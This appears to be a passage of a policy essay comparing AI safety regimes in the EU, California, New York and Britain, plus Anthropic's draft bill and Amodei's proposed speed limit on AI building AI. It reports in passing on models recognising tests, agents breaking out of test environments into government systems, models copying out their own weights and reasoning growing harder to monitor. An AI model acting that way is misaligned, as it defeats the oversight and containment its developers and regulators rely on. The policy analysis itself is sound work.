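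A model report has no single expiry date. The provider must update it when there are reasonable grounds to think that the justification has been seriously weakened, for example because:

- one of the conditions that the provider listed has come true
- the model has gained new abilities or tools, or people use it differently
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
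- better tests have cast doubt on the old results.

Because of the words "or a similar one", an accident at one company can require another to update its report. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish updating its report before releasing the change.

For its most capable models, the provider must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. An unchanged model can still become more dangerous as attackers learn how to use it, and the provider would then have to notice the increased risk without a scheduled update.

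The arrangement is weakest before release. Signatories promise to assess risk throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at chosen points during development, and to stop developing or using a model whose risks are unacceptable. But the full model report is due only when a model goes on the market. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so a model like it might never need a report.

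### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, these can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This splits the burden of proof. A signatory that can't justify its model's risks has broken its commitments, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. But under Article 93, the Commission can order new safeguards based on its own evaluation only if that evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If a provider's justification looks reasonable but rests on tests that the model may have recognised as tests, the Commission might find the argument weak and still lack the evidence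 to order any change.

Martino Lena thinks access to documents will not be enough, because providers make value judgements that look like technical details. For example, GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused to attempt dangerous tasks in tests of its abilities. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks.

The way a tester counts refusals can decide which tier a model falls into. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 57% if the tester leaves them out and 40% if they count as failures. If the tier begins at 60%, the model falls into it only under the most cautious method, which counts refusals as successes. OpenAI chose that method and disclosed it, but nothing required the company to present it as a choice to risk overestimating a model's abilities rather than underestimating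 them.

In a more worrying example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, because it regarded the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Better science would not settle whether that reason was good enough.

As a remedy, Martino Lena proposes that the regulator own a public list of the points where such judgements arise. Providers would record what they decided at each point and why, so officials could compare companies and challenge the outliers. This seems useful and fairly cheap. However, the list would not define how much risk is too much, and Martino Lena considers it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast.

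### California: disclosure without approval

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed. SB 53 does not require the "positive safety determination" that appeared in an early draft of SB 1047 and that Clymer and colleagues found nebulous.

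The law does define severity with numbers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
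- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The words "materially contribute" solve one problem with the 2024 proposal, because a model that made an already likely attack much more likely would probably count as a cause.

Other parts of the definition are narrower than they first appear. An attack on a city's water supply using AI-written scripts might not count, however many people it killed, because humans were directing it. Thirty separate attacks that each killed ten people would not count either, since no single incident would reach the minimum. The word "material" does not specify how likely the harm has to be.

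The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, according to the legislation-tracking service BillTrack50, more than $500 million in annual revenue. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses and how it draws on national and international standards. It must update the framework every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). Before or when it deploys a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

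The law also covers models that the public can't use. According to the digest of the bill published by CalMatters, a news organisation, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office that it will follow another reasonable schedule. A research model that never reaches the market could therefore appear in a Californian summary without needing a European model report. But the state receives only a summary of the company's own conclusions, not the full evidence behind them.

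No official approves a model under SB 53. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. A company that wrote a lax framework and followed it would comply with the last of these rules. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

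Critics doubt that California's SB 53 can constrain developers much. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Californian officials can't easily tell whether a company has left something out of a summary if they never see the full assessment.

The best defence of SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to write a stricter law well. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing it, describe a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policies, and acting too late can leave people exposed to serious harm. They see the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. It trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies some power to check what they report. (One of the guide's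 writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

SB 53's approach is close to the mildest use of safety cases that Buhl and colleagues describe, and it makes sense as long as a stricter stage follows. Singer and colleagues agree that California should go further, and they want it to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Until the state can do more of the verifying, "trust but verify" overstates what the law does.

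### Where New York differs

Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally gives them 15 days. The European Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. The RAISE Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

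The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have barred a company from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This would have limited the outcome but set no numerical threshold, and a developer would have needed to argue that its model met the limit. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to SB 53. New York therefore has a dedicated office and faster reporting than California, but no approval step or probability limit.

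### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Britain has decades of experience with safety cases in other industries, but no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' voluntary cooperation. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, members of Parliament from three parties warn that this cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or action when the public assessment differs from the company's. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access, as Martino Lena notes.

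The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and makes recommendations on each. It wants the government to define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, obtain evidence of safety before release, have someone independent check developers' claims, and gain the power to restrict or halt a deployment. Together, these changes would give Britain something very like the safety case regimes it already has for reactors and oil platforms.

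The changes would work much less well separately. California, for example, receives safety evidence but has no power to stop a release. If Britain gained that power without defining acceptable risk, officials would have to decide how much risk to accept for each model, probably under pressure from the company and its customers. If there were a limit but no independent checks, the developer would decide whether it had met the limit.

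The committee also wants controls on training, internal deployment and containment. It mentions recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Controls on public release alone would not have prevented these incidents. The committee recommends stronger safeguards for what it calls "irreversible release", such as publishing a model's weights.

It also suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The duty would set a goal and let each company choose how to meet it. But no developer can prevent all harm, so someone would still have to say how much prevention is enough, as HSE did for nuclear power.

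The committee says that decisions about the risks society accepts, and the safeguards against them, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Scientists and companies would inform these decisions but not make them. The committee doesn't claim that Britain can do this alone, since companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, build most of the leading models.

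The closest thing to a government response came on 30 November, when the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the exchange. Two months earlier, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, had written to Byrne only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham was more specific and set out four principles:

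- People should control AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and be able to intervene.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check whether developers are managing the risks.
- Governments should try to maximise the benefits of AI while reducing its dangers.

Byrne welcomed the principles as echoing the committee's report, and they do cover independent checks and incident reporting. They don't set a limit on risk, require evidence of safety before release or give the government a legal power to stop a deployment, although the call to "intervene" could lead to such a power. Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation that would continue during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

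He had good reason for urgency, because the AI Security Institute had just written to him that, on the current course, AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it called this highly uncertain. Independent checks may also be harder to secure than the principles suggest. Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

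### Anthropic's draft bill and the burden of proof

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

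The draft bill reverses the burden of proof in a safety case, so the government loses if the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI's admission in August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities was enough to defeat an inability argument, but the government could not win in court under the bill by showing only that the danger had not been ruled out.

Suppose officials examine 100 new models. The evidence shows whether 40 of them are safe, but it is inconclusive for the other 60, three of which are dangerous. If developers must prove safety, all 60 stay off the market, including 57 safe ones. If the government must prove danger, all 60 go on sale, including the three dangerous ones. Requiring proof of safety is the better rule if releasing a dangerous model does more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The harm seems very likely to be that much greater if a dangerous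 model would cause thousands of deaths, but this is less obvious if the safe models would have saved many lives.

The word "imminent" makes the government's task harder. Harm from a planted security flaw or stolen weights could come years later, so it is not imminent on the day of release, when blocking the model would do the most good. The government would also have to build its case from evidence held mostly by the company. The draft would not require a licence for the outside evaluators who might help.

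There are two reasons to put some of the burden of proof on the government. An official who can refuse permission without giving evidence could use that power to punish a company for its politics or protect a favoured rival, and court review makes this harder. Requiring proof of safety under a very strict limit can also amount to a ban. A right of appeal would address the worry about arbitrary decisions while still requiring the developer to make the safety case. The court could review whether the regulator had judged that case reasonably.

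The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which might have removed disclosure duties without replacing them with a strong federal power. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a different plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The legislation would let the government block risky training. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he thinks companies can build it safely.

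Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, along with a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model.

The length of the wait makes a large difference if development is fast. Suppose a company could build a new model in 60 days with the last one's help, and couldn't start without that help. With no wait, it would build about six models a year. A 14-day wait would reduce this to about five, a 60-day wait to three and a 90-day wait to between two and three. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

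A waiting period is a specific rule, not a safety case. Anyone can check whether a company waited 60 days, but waiting does not make a dangerous model safe. The delay is useful if people spend it gathering evidence. A law could require the developer to use the wait to finish a safety case for the model's use in research, and could extend the wait if the case failed.

The rule also depends on what counts as "much stronger". A developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each too minor to trigger it, just as a limit per window encourages very short windows. To prevent this, the law would need to compare each new model with the last one that went through a full wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

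Amodei's plans have drawn criticism from opposite directions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November outline "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Rules proposed by a leading company may well suit it, since it can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a newcomer. But that doesn't mean the rules are wrong, and Anthropic would face the longest wait whenever it had the strongest model.

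*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's earlier essay from September, which also called for slower development. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. But Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive proposed the rules. Karpf mainly questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

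Amodei replies, in effect, that a leading company can prompt others to improve their practices. Amodei describes telling new recruits to let rival employers know which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join, after which the rivals became more interested in those practices. This may well work for measures that help with recruitment, but it is less likely to work for a wait that makes a company lose its lead, which is presumably why Amodei wants Congress to require the wait.

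### Who should set the limit

In Europe and California, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Developers know their models best, but they also profit from releasing them, and no developer is responsible for the combined risk.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has the better argument here. An engineer may be able to estimate that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but engineering can't show whether the medicines the model might help discover are worth that risk. The people who would bear the risk should be able to remove whoever accepts it on their behalf. Britain's nuclear regulator reached a similar view about the benefits of reactors.

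But governments have interests of their own. In its report *Guardrails for growth*, the committee hopes that Britain will earn money by exporting AI testing and assurance. A government that wants investment, or wants to stay ahead of a rival country, might choose a lax limit. An independent regulator could make this less likely by publishing the limit with its reasoning and inviting objections before using it.

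Martino Lena's doubt about fixed standards applies much more to tests than to a limit on harm. A hacking test can become useless within a year because models get better at it. A limit on the chance of a catastrophe, such as less than one in 10,000 per year, doesn't go out of date in this way. British nuclear inspectors still use figures for individual risk that date from about 1990. It would therefore make sense for elected governments to set the severity threshold and the total yearly risk, and for a specialist regulator to divide that total among developers and keep the tests current.

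No national government can do this for the whole world. Britain could refuse to let a company sell a model in Britain, but it could not stop the company from training or using the model in California, and an accident there might still harm people in Britain. The committee is collecting evidence on an international convention for 2027, and Burnham wants to discuss "global guardrails" at the G20. Countries would probably find it easier to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, and on reporting incidents across borders, than on a shared probability.

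At present, the exact risk limit may matter less than who has the burden of proof. Suppose honest estimates of a model's yearly risk range from one in 100,000 to one in 100. Limits of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 both fall inside that range, so the evidence can't show whether the model meets either. Under either limit, the model stays off the market if the developer has to prove safety, and goes on sale if the government has to prove danger.

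The regimes and proposals give these answers to the five questions:

| | Claim | System | Window | Limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | the model's systemic risks are acceptable | one model, taking account of the software around it | up to six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; less if events undermine the report | tiers that the provider defines, plus a safety margin | the provider; the Commission can intervene |
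| California's SB 53 | the developer has assessed catastrophic risk and follows its own framework | frontier models, including those in internal use | framework updated yearly; internal-use summaries every three months by default | no probability; over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, defines severity | the developer; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | much the same as in California | much the same as in California | incident reports within 72 hours | no probability | the developer; a state office assesses it and the attorney general can sue |
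| Commons committee | evidence shows that the model is safe enough to release | models in training, internal use and public use | not specified | harms and risk thresholds for the government to define | the government, accountable to Parliament |
| Anthropic's draft bill | the government must show that the model is dangerous | the model the government wants to block | no expiry; the model stays in use unless a court blocks it | "imminent catastrophic risk", with no probability | a court |
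| Amodei's outline | the developer has assessed the risks and outsiders have tested the model | frontier models, including their use in building new ones | a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | a limit on speed, not a probability | the developer, unless the government blocks risky training |
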